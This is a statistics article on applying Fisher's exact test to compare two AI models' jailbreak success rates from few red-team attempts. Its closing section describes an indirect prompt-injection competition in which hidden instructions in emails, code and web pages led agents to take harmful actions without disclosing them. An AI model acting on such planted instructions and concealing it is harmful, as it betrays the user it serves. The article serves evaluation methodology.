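# Fisher's exact test for comparing the jailbreak rates of two AI models from few attempts: when its fixed totals hold

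## Two models, a few attempts and one table

Fisher's exact test is a statistical test that researchers use on small tables of counts to compare two groups on an outcome that either happens or does not, such as recovery under two treatments. It measures how easily chance alone could have produced the difference between the groups. The British statistician Ronald Fisher added it to his textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* in 1934, according to Agresti's *A Survey of Exact Inference for Contingency Tables* (1992). The test is called "exact" because its p-value comes from counting possible outcomes directly, without the large-sample approximations behind most tests of the time.

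A red team attacks an AI model to find out where its safeguards fail, and often has only a small sample of attempts. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a red team makes ten jailbreak attempts on each of two models, A and B, and a judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Four attempts succeed against model A and none succeed against model B. Is that evidence that model B is safer?

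| | Successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The margins of this two-by-two table are its row and column totals, which are ten attempts for each model, and four successes and sixteen failures overall. Given the margins, any one of the four inner counts determines the other three.

The attack success rate, meaning successes divided by attempts, is 40% for model A and 0% for model B. These rates describe the twenty attempts made so far, but the red team wants to know about attempts it has not made. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an observed success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and a claim that one system is safer as a claim about those probabilities. Such a claim needs, at a minimum, a hypothesis test. Many evaluations don't include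 one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 published benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Arawjo's own software for small evaluations gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give none for ten attempts per model.

The test's result also depends on how the judge marks each response, and judges differ a great deal. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues put the same 520 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama model and had several evaluators mark the same responses. One automated classifier found the older model more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%. Another found the newer model more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%. Human labels showed hardly any difference. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues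 report that one class of attacks had a mean success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a stricter AI judge. A p-value doesn't correct for disagreement between judges, so success has to be defined before the successes are counted.

### The vocabulary of a test

A test starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that the two models are equally easy to jailbreak. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as lopsided as the red team's. For 4 successes against 0, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.087, counting lopsided results in either direction.

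Before looking at any results, the red team picks a threshold, usually 5%, and declares a difference only if the p-value is at or below it. This threshold is the test's nominal level, the maximum rate of false alarms the test is meant to allow. The p-value in the running example is 0.087, so the team does not declare a difference. This does not show that the two models are equal, because, as Fisher insisted, an experiment can disprove a null hypothesis but never prove it.

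A test's actual false-positive rate can differ from its nominal level, here 5%. If both models produce prohibited output in 20% of attempts and the red team repeats the ten-against-ten comparison thousands of times, chance alone will occasionally give a lopsided table with a p-value under 5%. The share of repetitions in which this happens is the actual false-positive rate. Statisticians call the test conservative if this rate is below the nominal level.

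Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Suppose model A's true success probability is 40% and model B's is zero. With ten attempts each, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 5% only if A succeeds at least five times, which happens 37% of the time. The red team would therefore miss a gap of forty percentage points in almost two comparisons out of three. The running example's four successes against none is the most likely result under those probabilities, and its p-value is above 5%.

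### Eight cups of tea

Fisher explained the logic of significance tests with a tea-tasting experiment in a 1935 chapter, later reprinted in an anthology as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956). A woman claims she can tell whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four with milk first and four with tea first, and serves them in random order. The woman knows there are four of each kind and must divide the cups into two sets of four.

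The results form a two-by-two table, with how each cup was made in the rows and her answers in the columns. Both rows add up to four because the experimenter poured four cups of each kind. Both columns add up to four because the instructions require her to name four. These totals are called fixed margins because the design sets them before anyone sees a result, and they stay the same whether or not she can taste the difference.

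There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, and only one is entirely right, so a taster who guesses sorts every cup correctly with probability 1/70, or 1.4%. There are 16 ways to get three of each kind right and one of each wrong. To judge that result, Fisher also counted the perfect one, because a result is not impressive if guessers often do as well or better. That gives a probability of 17/70, or 24%. Under the 5% convention, only a perfect score is significant. The actual false-positive rate is then 1.4%, so the test can be conservative even in the design that suits it best.

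The random order protects the calculation from other differences between the cups. Fisher noted that if sugar had been added to all the milk-first cups and no others, a taster who couldn't tell whether the milk went in first might group the cups by sweetness and classify them all correctly half the time. A red team runs the same risk if its best attacker makes all the attempts on model A.

Using more cups makes the experiment more sensitive, Fisher's term for roughly what later statisticians call power. With six cups of each kind, a taster can confuse one pair and still pass, because a guesser does that well or better in only 37 cases out of 924. Fisher also described a way to gain sensitivity without adding cups, which was to decide how to make each one by tossing a coin. A guesser then has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right and a 9 in 256 chance, or 3.5%, of getting at least seven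 right, so a taster can make one mistake and still pass. However, this leaves the number of milk-first cups to chance. Fisher thought the method was a poor choice for a tasting because all eight cups would occasionally be made the same way, which would bewilder the taster and leave her nothing to compare.

Most people would probably not fix both margins unprompted. Fanshawe (2021), in *Discovering experimental design*, set the tea-tasting problem to groups of medical students at Oxford. Of 61 groups, 28 chose the coin-toss design and 20 chose four cups of each kind. Almost all of them decided not to tell the taster how many of each to expect. Without that information, a taster may answer "milk first" three times or six, so the column totals are not fixed.

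### Three designs behind one table

A finished table doesn't show how its data were collected. In *Contingency Tables Are Not All the Same*, Howell suggests imagining that the data were collected again and checking which totals could change. If the Vermont legislature in one of his examples voted again, there would still be 44 women and 101 men, but the number of votes in favour might change. The table in the running example could come from any of three designs, which differ in which totals could change.

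A red team could fix both margins by copying the tea experiment. It would randomly assign ten of twenty prompts to each model, then give all twenty responses, without the models' names, to a judge who must pick the four most harmful. Those four count as the successes, so their total is fixed. Only the number from model A can vary, from zero to four, which leaves five possible tables. If the models are equally vulnerable, the judge's four picks are in effect a random draw from the twenty responses. Fisher's test uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome of such a draw.

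Far more often, the red team makes ten attempts on each model and the judge marks each response separately, so the design fixes only the number of attempts per model. Each model can have from zero to ten successes, which makes 121 possible tables. Each model's count follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a set number of independent attempts with the same probability of success. If that probability is 20% for both models, the probability of four successes in ten attempts is 210 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8⁶, or 8.8%, where 210 is the number of ways to place four successes among ten attempts. The probability of no successes in ten attempts is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. Multiplying the two gives 0.95% for the whole table.

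An experiment can also fix only the total number of attempts. For example, a chat service might send each incoming conversation to model A or model B by a virtual coin toss, with the red team stopping after twenty attempts. The number of attempts on each model and the number of successes are then both random. Each attempt falls into one of the table's four cells, and the counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. Twenty attempts can produce 1,771 different tables.

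| What the design fixes | Probability model | Counts left to chance | Possible tables | Probability of the 4-against-0 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per model and total successes | Hypergeometric | 1 | 5 | 4.3% |
| Attempts per model | Two binomials | 2 | 121 | 0.95% |
| Overall attempts | Multinomial | 3 | 1,771 | 0.17% |

The probabilities in the last column are for two models that each have a true success probability of 20%. Martín Andrés, Álvarez Hernández and Gayá Moreno (2023), in *The Yates, Conover, and Mantel statistics in 2×2 tables revisited (and extended)*, sort the designs by the number of counts left to chance. The probabilities fall as that number rises. If a coin toss assigns each of twenty attempts to a model, each model gets ten attempts 17.6% of the time, and 17.6% of 0.95% is 0.17%. Two models with ten attempts each produce exactly four successes in total 21.8%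 of the time. All four are model A's in 4.3% of those cases, which gives the 0.95% in the table.

The 4.3% is convenient because it does not depend on the 20% success probability, which no red team knows in advance. If the true probability were 40% for both models, the two-binomial figure would drop from 0.95% to 0.15%, while the hypergeometric figure would stay at 4.3%. The success probability is a "nuisance parameter" here, an unknown quantity that affects the calculation but is not of interest. We can remove it by "conditioning" on the observed total of successes, which means considering only tables with that total.

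How a test handles the nuisance parameter can determine whether a result is significant. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, analyse a table with 1 success in 10 against 5 in 10. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.141 and a likelihood-ratio test gives 0.049, so only the second result is significant at the 5% level. Choi and colleagues trace such conflicts to how the table arose and how the nuisance parameter was removed.

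In most red-team comparisons, the evaluators choose the number of attempts per model and leave the number of successes to chance. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), for example, gives each of seven models 250 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend equal numbers of responses whenever anyone compares success rates, which also fixes only the attempts. In *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) call this the basic design of randomised medical trials and describe the design with both margins fixed as "hardly ever used in practice". Agresti also names two independent binomials as the most common model for such tables, and uses the hypergeometric to describe the sampling directly only when both sets of totals are naturally fixed.

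Evaluators often use Fisher's test even when the total number of successes isn't fixed in advance. Wan and colleagues applied it to their two Llama models, whose human-labelled success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% gave a p-value of 0.66, although their design did not fix the total of 48 successes. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) compares three AI models on 300 responses per scenario and uses the test for every pair. In the running example, the red team chose to make ten attempts per model and got four successes in total. Fisher's test treats that total as fixed too, so it considers only five possible tables, although the design allowed 121. How much a red team can conclude from a p-value of 0.087 depends on how many false alarms or missed differences this assumption causes.

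## How to compute Fisher's test on a small red-team result

The red team in the running example can work out its p-value of 0.087 by hand. The calculation starts with a binomial distribution for each model and ends with the hypergeometric distribution that Fisher used for the tea experiment.

### How the unknown success rate cancels

Under the null hypothesis both models have the same success probability, *r*, which the red team doesn't know. Let C(*n*, *k*) stand for the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*, so that C(10, 4) is 210. If *a* attempts succeed against model A and *b* against model B, multiplying the two binomial probabilities gives the probability of the table:

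C(10, *a*) × C(10, *b*) × *r*ᵃ⁺ᵇ × (1 − *r*)²⁰⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ

The unknown *r* enters only through the total number of successes, *a* + *b*. Every table with four successes has the same factor, *r*⁴ × (1 − *r*)¹⁶, whether the split is four against none or two against two. The probability of getting that total from all twenty attempts contains the same factor:

C(20, *a* + *b*) × *r*ᵃ⁺ᵇ × (1 − *r*)²⁰⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of the table among all tables with the same total. The factors containing *r* cancel, which leaves the hypergeometric formula:

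C(10, *a*) × C(10, *b*) / C(20, *a* + *b*)

We condition on the total to get this cancellation, which removes the nuisance parameter *r*. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 x 2 Contingency Tables*, gives an example with five trials per group. The chance that the first group gets at least three more successes than the second is 5.5% if *r* is 50% but 3.1% if *r* is 25%, so the same result could fall on either side of a 5% threshold. Among tables with five successes in total, the chance is 10.3% whatever *r* is.

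Yates also notes that the total gives a "sufficient" estimate of *r*, meaning that if the models have equal jailbreak rates, how the successes split between them gives no further information about *r* once the total is known.

### Four successes against none, and five

There are 4,845 ways to place four successes among twenty attempts, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. They divide among the five possible tables as follows.

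| Successes against A | Successes against B | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 210 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 1,200 | 24.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 2,025 | 41.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 1,200 | 24.8% |
| 0 | 4 | 210 | 4.3% |

All four successes fall on model A in 210 of the 4,845 ways, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.043. A one-sided p-value counts only results in the same direction as the observed one. A two-sided p-value also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, which here are the 210 ways in which all four successes fall on model B. This gives 420/4,845, or 0.087.

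With five successes against none, the one-sided p-value is C(10, 5)/C(20, 5) = 252/15,504, or 0.016, and the two-sided p-value is 0.033, which is significant at the 5% level.

If model B has also had successes, the calculation must include the tables that are more lopsided than the observed one. For five successes against one, the red team adds the 2,520 ways of getting that split to the 210 ways of getting six against none, and divides by 38,760. The one-sided p-value is 0.070 and the two-sided p-value is 0.141, the same as for the table with 5 in 10 and 1 in 10 that Choi and colleagues analysed. A single success against model B thus raises the two-sided p-value from 0.033 to 0.141. With ten attempts per model, the requirements for a two-sided p-value below 5% are steep:

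| Successes against B | Successes needed against A | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.011 |

### When a one-sided test is legitimate

In the running example, the one-sided p-value is below 5% and the two-sided p-value is above it, so the difference is significant at the 5% level only under the one-sided test. A red team may use the one-sided test if it chose the direction before seeing any results and would not report a difference in the other direction. For example, a one-sided test is suitable if model B is model A with an added safeguard and the only question is whether the safeguard makes jailbreaks harder. It also suits the tea experiment, because only correct answers support the taster's claim. R Documentation's *Fisher's Exact Test for Count Data*, a manual page for the statistical software R, uses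 a one-sided test for that experiment.

A red team comparing two rival products usually doesn't predict which one will be jailbroken more often. If it picks the direction of a one-sided test to match the results, it would declare a difference whether all four jailbreaks were of the first model or all four were of the second. When the models are equally vulnerable and there are four jailbreaks in total, one of these two results occurs 8.7% of the time, so the one-sided p-value of 4.3% understates the risk of a false alarm.

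Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, favour the stricter approach of running a one-sided test in each direction with a 2.5% threshold. The two thresholds add up to 5%, and the researcher can still say which group has the higher rate. The running example's p-value of 0.043 is above the 2.5% threshold.

### Two conventions for a two-sided p-value

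When both models get the same number of attempts, every table has a mirror image with the same probability, so "equally lopsided in the other direction" has a clear meaning. When the numbers differ, there may be no mirror image, and statisticians use two main conventions for the two-sided p-value. The first doubles the one-sided p-value, up to a maximum of 1. The second adds up the probabilities of all tables that have the observed total and are no more probable than the observed table. R and the Python library SciPy use the second.

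Suppose a red team makes four attempts on model A, of which three succeed, and five on model B, of which none do. There are 84 ways to place three successes among nine attempts, and in four of them all three fall on model A, so the one-sided p-value is 4/84, or 0.048. One convention for the two-sided p-value sums the probabilities of all tables with the same totals that are no more probable than the observed one. Every other table is more probable here, so the two-sided p-value is also 0.048. Another convention doubles the one-sided p-value, which gives 0.095. At the 0.05 level, the red team would declare a difference only if it used the first convention.

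In a 1946 letter to Fisher, which Yates reprints, the statistician David Finney objected that doubling the probability may not correspond to any actual set of tables in the opposite direction. Fisher replied that it didn't need to. He saw doubling the probability as the same as halving the threshold, so a researcher who accepts an overall risk of one in twenty allows one in forty in each direction.

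Yates agreed with Fisher and showed how erratic the alternative can be. He compared doubling with a relative of the summing rule that counts every table at least as far from the expected result as the observed one. For 0 successes in 20 against 14 in 60, doubling gives a p-value of 0.023 and the alternative gives 0.036. Removing one failure from the larger group should hardly matter, but the alternative's p-value drops to 0.016, while the doubled one drops only to 0.021.

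The summing rule can jump in the same way. Fay and Hunsberger analyse 8 successes in 14 against 1 in 7, where summing gives a p-value of 0.159 and doubling gives 0.157. Nearly half of the 0.159 comes from one table in the opposite direction that is exactly as probable as the observed one. If that table were even slightly more probable, the rule would leave it out and the p-value would be 0.087.

Doubling the one-sided p-value is the better choice for most red teams, because they want to show that the models differ and say which is more vulnerable. A doubled p-value of 0.04 can be halved to support a one-sided claim at 0.02, but a summed p-value can't be halved this way. In the example with four and five attempts, the summed and one-sided p-values are both 0.048, so halving the summed value would overstate the evidence.

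### How few attempts are too few

With three attempts per model, the most lopsided result is three successes on one model and none on the other. There are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to place three successes among six attempts, and two of them are this lopsided, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A two-sided test therefore cannot reach the 5% level with three attempts per model. With four attempts per model the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, and with five it is 2/252, or 0.008.

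The total number of successes also limits how small the p-value can be. With ten attempts per model and four successes in total, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.087, so no split of those four successes between the models could have been significant. With three successes in total the minimum is 0.21, and with two it is 0.47.

If every attempt fails on both models, or every attempt succeeds, only one table is possible and the p-value is 1. Yates points out that such results can still be informative. In his example of an inoculation trial, finding no infections in either group suggests that few subjects were at risk, and finding infections in everyone suggests that the inoculation isn't very effective. A red team might similarly conclude that its attacks were too weak to test either model, or that neither model resists them well.

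Many comparisons involve one model that no attack has broken. The other model then needs about five or six successes, however many attempts the red team makes:

| Attempts per model | p-value for 5 against 0 | p-value for 6 against 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.027 |

When all the successes are against one model, four are enough for significance at the 5% level only with four or five attempts per model. Five are enough up to 24 attempts per model, and beyond that the red team needs six. The requirement levels off at six because, with very many attempts on two equal models, each success is like a coin toss between A and B. Five tosses all land on the same side with probability 2/32, or 6.3%, and six do so with probability 2/64, or 3.1%. More attempts help by producing more successes. If attacks on model A succeed 10% of the time, the red team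 should expect to need 50 or 60 attempts on it to get five or six successes.

Extra attempts on only one model can even reduce the power, as Fay and Hunsberger show for a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. With four attempts per model, the result is significant only if all four succeed on model A and none succeed on model B. A fifth attempt on B doesn't relax this requirement, and it adds one more attempt that must fail. If the true success probabilities are 90% for A and 10% for B, the power falls from 43% to 39%.

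### The odds ratio and its interval

Software for Fisher's test usually reports the size of the difference between the models as an odds ratio, which the p-value doesn't measure. The odds of a jailbreak are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio is model A's odds divided by model B's. If 5 in 10 attempts succeed against A and 1 in 10 against B, the odds are 1 and 1/9, and the odds ratio is 9. An odds ratio of 1 means the models are equally easy to jailbreak.

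Fisher's test uses the odds ratio because it is the only feature of the two success probabilities that still matters once the total is fixed. To find the probabilities of the five tables in the running example under an odds ratio other than 1, we multiply each table's number of ways by the odds ratio once for every success against model A. If the odds ratio is *w*, the probability of four successes against none is

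210*w*⁴ / (210 + 1,200*w* + 2,025*w*² + 1,200*w*³ + 210*w*⁴)

A 95% confidence interval contains all the odds ratios that a test would not reject at the 5% level. In the running example, with a threshold of 2.5% in each direction, the lower limit is the value of *w* at which the expression above equals 2.5%, which is about 0.77. There is no upper limit, because four successes against none becomes more probable as *w* grows. The data are therefore compatible with model A being slightly harder to jailbreak than model B, and also with it being much easier. For five successes against none, the interval runs from about 1.2 to infinity and excludes 1.

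SciPy and R can report different odds ratios for the same table. In a mailing-list thread, *Why stats.fisher_exact gives results different from R?*, a user asks about 8 successes in 10 against 1 in 6. SciPy gives an odds ratio of 20 and R gives 15.5, although both give a p-value of 0.035. SciPy's *fisher_exact* calculates the odds ratio directly from the four counts, according to its manual page. R reports the "conditional" estimate, which is the odds ratio that makes the observed table most probable among tables with the same row and column totals. SciPy's separate *odds_ratio* function gives the conditional estimate by default.

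The intervals can differ too. R's interval for that table runs from 1.009 to 1,050. SciPy's *OddsRatioResult.confidence_interval* gives an exact interval for the conditional estimate and an approximate one for the direct estimate. The approximate interval here is roughly 1.4 to 283, which overstates how informative the sixteen attempts are. Its formula includes 1 divided by each of the four counts, so it fails in the running example, where one count is zero.

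Most readers would find a difference in attack success rates easier to understand than an odds ratio. For the difference, Fay and Hunsberger recommend "melded" intervals, which combine an exact interval for each model's rate and agree with Fisher's one-sided test on whether the rates differ. In the running example, the 95% melded interval is about −4 to 74 percentage points. Extensive calculations support the claim that melded intervals always have their stated coverage, but nobody has fully proved it.

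### When the p-value and the interval disagree

A red team's software may report a p-value below 5% alongside a 95% interval for the odds ratio that includes 1. Fay (2026), in *exact2x2*, gives the example of 6 events in 18 against 12 in 17, for which R's standard function reports a p-value of 0.044 and an interval from 0.039 to 1.056. They disagree because R computes the p-value by summing and the interval by doubling. The doubled p-value is 0.061, which agrees with R's interval. The interval that matches the summed p-value runs from 0.044 to 0.917 and excludes 1.

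Fay and Hunsberger found the same mixture of defaults in the statistical package SAS. In an earlier article, *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data* (2010), Fay warns that such contradictions are not rare. Red teams can avoid this one by making the same number of attempts on each model, because the two conventions then give the same p-value.

The p-value and the interval can also disagree even when the software uses the summing rule for both. Fay and Hunsberger's example compares 7 events in 262 with 30 in 494. The summed p-value for an odds ratio of 1 is 0.04996, so the test narrowly rejects equality, but it does not reject an odds ratio of 0.99 (p = 0.05005) or 1.01 (p = 0.05006). The odds ratios it does not reject run from 0.177 to 0.993 and from 1.006 to 1.014. An interval cannot have a gap, so the matching interval runs from 0.177 to 1.014 and includes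 1, even though the test rejected it.

The summed p-value can disagree with the confidence interval because a small change in the assumed odds ratio can change which tables are no more probable than the observed one, making the p-value jump. The doubled p-value changes smoothly, so it always agrees with the interval built from it. Fay's exact2x2 package for R calculates the doubled p-value and its interval if the user selects the "central" option.

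## Fixing the attempts per model: valid but conservative

Fisher's test treats the total number of jailbreaks as fixed even when the design fixes only the number of attempts per model. This mismatch never raises the false-positive rate above 5%. But the rate is usually far below 5%, and the test misses many real differences, especially when jailbreaks are rare.

### Why false positives stay at or below 5%

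Fay and Hunsberger call a p-value "valid" if, when the null hypothesis is true, its chance of falling at or below any threshold is no greater than that threshold, whatever success probability the two models share. Statisticians use "exact" in at least four ways, and Fay and Hunsberger reserve it for valid methods. An exact test with a 5% threshold therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and possibly much less.

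The proof for Fisher's test takes two steps. Suppose the models are equally vulnerable, and take any total number of successes, *t*. Among the results with that total, find the least lopsided one that is still significant. Its p-value is the combined probability of all results at least as lopsided, which include every other significant result with the same total. That p-value is at most 5%, so:

P(significant, given total *t*) ≤ 5%

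The overall false-positive rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each total occurs:

P(significant) = Σ P(total *t*) × P(significant, given total *t*) ≤ Σ P(total *t*) × 5% = 5%

The models' shared success probability affects how often each total number of successes occurs. But the test's false positive rate is at most 5% for every total, so the average over all totals is also at most 5%. This proof applies whether or not the design fixed the total, as long as the attempts are independent.

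### The results that count as significant

With ten attempts per model, 34 of the 121 possible tables have a two-sided p-value of 5% or less. Model A has more successes in half of them, and model B in the other half. The table below lists the splits with the larger count first. Its last column gives the probability that a result with that total number of successes is significant in either direction when the two models are equally vulnerable.

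| Total successes | Significant splits | False-positive rate at that total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | none | 0% |
| 5 | 5–0 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 6–0 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 7–0 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 7–1, 8–0 | 2.0% |
| 9 | 8–1, 9–0 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 8–2, 9–1, 10–0 | 2.3% |
| 11 | 9–2, 10–1 | 0.5% |
| 12 | 9–3, 10–2 | 2.0% |
| 13 | 10–3 | 0.3% |
| 14 | 10–4 | 1.1% |
| 15 | 10–5 | 3.3% |
| 16 to 20 | none | 0% |

The false positive rate never reaches 5%, and it moves up and down as the total number of successes grows. With seven successes it is only 0.3%, because a 6–1 split has a p-value of 0.057, just above the threshold.

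Before computers made the calculations easy, researchers looked up significant results in printed tables. Latscha extended these tables to groups of up to 20 in *Tests of Significance in a 2x2 Contingency Table*. With 20 attempts per model, the pairs of jailbreak counts that just reach the two-sided 5% level include 5–0, 7–1, 9–2, 10–3 and 11–4. The editors caution in the foreword that the true probabilities are often "very considerably less" than the levels in the column headings.

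### The actual false-positive rate

*Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials* (Hasselblad and Lokhnygina, 2007) gives a formula for the actual false-positive rate that needs no simulation. We calculate the probability of every possible table from the two binomial distributions and add up the probabilities of the significant ones. The sum is the false-positive rate when the two success probabilities are equal and the power when they differ.

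Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time on both models. Twenty attempts, ten per model, then produce exactly five successes in 17.5% of experiments, and 3.3% of those experiments end in a 5–0 split in either direction. These splits add 0.57 percentage points to the false-positive rate. Larger totals add another 0.19 points, for a rate of 0.76%.

| True success rate of both models | Experiments in which no split could be significant | Actual false-positive rate |
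|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 0.008% |
| 10% | 95.7% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 63.0% | 0.76% |
| 30% | 23.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The false alarm rate peaks at 1.3%, when attacks succeed half the time. If attacks succeed 10% of the time, the red team raises a false alarm in about one in 870 comparisons, although its 5% threshold allows one in 20.

More attempts make the test less conservative, but only slowly. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina found that the highest actual false-positive rate was 3.3% with 25 people per group, below 3.5% with 50, and below 4% with 100. Crans and Shuster (2008), in *How conservative is Fisher's exact test?*, made similar calculations for groups of up to 125. They judged the test too conservative for planning clinical trials because it can require more participants than necessary.

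Those figures are for the success rate at which the test performs best, and highly resistant models will be far from that rate. With 100 attempts on each of two models that are both jailbroken in 1% of attempts, the false-positive rate is about 0.04%.

Confidence intervals built from the test are also conservative, so they are wider than they need to be. Agresti (2001), in *Exact inference for categorical data*, drew 10,000 random pairs of success probabilities and assumed ten observations per group. The exact 95% interval for the odds ratio contained the true value 99.0% of the time on average, and at least 97.0% of the time for every pair.

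### Why the test is conservative

Many guides attribute the test's conservatism to the free total. In *Fisher's exact test of independence*, a page of an online statistics handbook for biologists, McDonald writes that the test is "somewhat conservative" when the design leaves one or both sets of totals free. A reader might conclude that fixing both sets would raise the false-positive rate to 5%.

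Fixing both sets of totals would not stop the test from being conservative. Suppose the red team gives a judge twenty responses, ten from each model, and asks for the ten most harmful. This design fixes both sets of totals, but the false-positive rate at the 5% threshold is only 2.3%. An 8–2 split has a p-value of 2.3%, and the next most even split, 7–3, has a p-value of 18%, with no possible result in between. If the judge were asked for the seven most harmful responses, the false-positive rate would be 0.3%. With four, as in the running example, it would be zero.

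The p-value can take only a few values, and the largest one at or below 5% is usually well below it. This discreteness is also why the actual false positive rate in Fisher's tea experiment is only 1.4%.

In theory, statisticians can fix this by adding a random draw. In the tea experiment, the researcher would always count a perfect score as significant and would count three correct cups of each kind as significant 16% of the time, which makes the false-positive rate exactly 5%. In the running example, a red team following the same rule would declare a difference 58% of the time after four successes against none.

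A free total does not in itself make the test conservative. If the red team uses a random draw to bring the false-positive rate to exactly 5% at every total, the average over all totals is also exactly 5%, however often each total occurs. The method is impractical, though, because it sometimes declares a difference when no attack on either model has worked. Two analysts using it can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Fay and Hunsberger calculate that they would disagree 42% of the time when comparing 1 success in 6 with 7 in 9 at a one-sided 2.5% threshold.

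The free total determines how often an experiment has too few successes for any split to be significant. At a true success rate of 10%, 96% of experiments have four successes or fewer, which is too few. In the other 4%, the gaps between p-values lower the false-positive rate from 5% to 2.7%. Including the experiments with too few successes lowers the overall rate to 0.1%. At a true rate of 50%, almost every experiment has enough successes, and the gaps alone lower the rate to 1.3%.

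Discreteness is extreme when the totals are so small that even the smallest possible p-value is above 5%. Choi and colleagues likewise attribute the test's conservatism mainly to discreteness, and add that discreteness affects conditional tests much more than unconditional ones. McDonald's statement is therefore partly right. A design with a free total has many more possible results, and a test that uses them all, such as Boschloo's, can have a false positive rate closer to 5%.

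### Who pays for a conservative test

A low false-positive rate is sometimes an advantage. Agresti recommends exact methods where someone must guarantee the error rate, as in drug approval or a lawsuit. A red team may want the same guarantee before publicly announcing that a competitor's model is less safe.

Hasselblad and Lokhnygina describe a small trial of a drug for cardiogenic shock, in which 4 of 15 treated patients and 10 of 15 untreated patients died. The investigators reported a p-value of 0.028, which matches the result of a chi-squared test, an approximate method. Fisher's test gives 0.066. A second trial found no evidence that the drug worked, although the two trials differed in important ways. Using Fisher's test in the first trial might have prevented some premature optimism about the drug.

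The same caution can be dangerous in a test for harm. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina's other example is a trial of the blood thinner enoxaparin, which doctors suspected of causing more bleeding than ordinary heparin. Major bleeding affected 18 of 1,940 patients on enoxaparin and 8 of 1,965 on heparin. The analysis plan specified Fisher's test, which gives a p-value of 0.0501. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina argue that calling this result non-significant would misrepresent the evidence.

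Red-teaming is usually closer to the bleeding example. If a developer compares a new model with its predecessor, a false alarm leads to some extra testing, whereas a missed difference could mean releasing a model that is easier to jailbreak. A conservative test produces fewer false alarms but misses more differences. Yates objected to judging tests by whether they reach a nominal level, but a team that uses 5% as its cut-off will still miss more differences with a conservative test.

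### How often the test misses a real difference

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on model A and 10% of the time on model B. With ten attempts on each, a significant result most often comes from at least five successes on A (62% probability) and none on B (35%), a combination that occurs in 22% of experiments. Other significant results, such as seven successes on A and one on B, or eight and two, bring the power to 30%. The red team would therefore miss this large difference in seven comparisons out of ten.

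The next table keeps model B's true rate at 10% and varies model A's.

| Model A's true success rate | Power with 10 attempts each | Power with 20 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 24% |
| 40% | 15% | 49% |
| 50% | 30% | 74% |
| 60% | 47% | 91% |
| 70% | 67% | 98% |
| 80% | 84% | over 99% |

Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. With ten attempts each, model A would have to fail almost 80% of the time for the test to reach that power. With twenty attempts each, a gap of fifty percentage points is enough, but the test would still usually miss a difference between failure rates of 30% and 10%.

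### What twenty attempts could detect in 2026

Recent models often have much lower rates than these. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The attackers hid instructions in material, such as emails, code and web pages, that an AI agent would read while doing a task for a user. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 19,600 attempts).

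Suppose a red team made twenty attempts on each of these two models, and the competition's rates were the true ones. Although Gemini's rate is 17 times as high as Claude's, Fisher's test would have only 2% power to detect the difference. In 15% of comparisons, no attack would succeed on either model. With ten attempts on each model, the power would be below 0.1%.

With twenty attempts per model, the test has 80% power to distinguish a model with a true rate of 0.5% from another only if the other's rate is at least about 33%, almost four times the highest rate in the competition. To detect the difference between 8.5% and 0.5% with 80% power, the red team would need about 110 attempts per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0%, and distinguishing it from Opus 4.5 would take roughly 5,000 attempts per model by a standard approximation.

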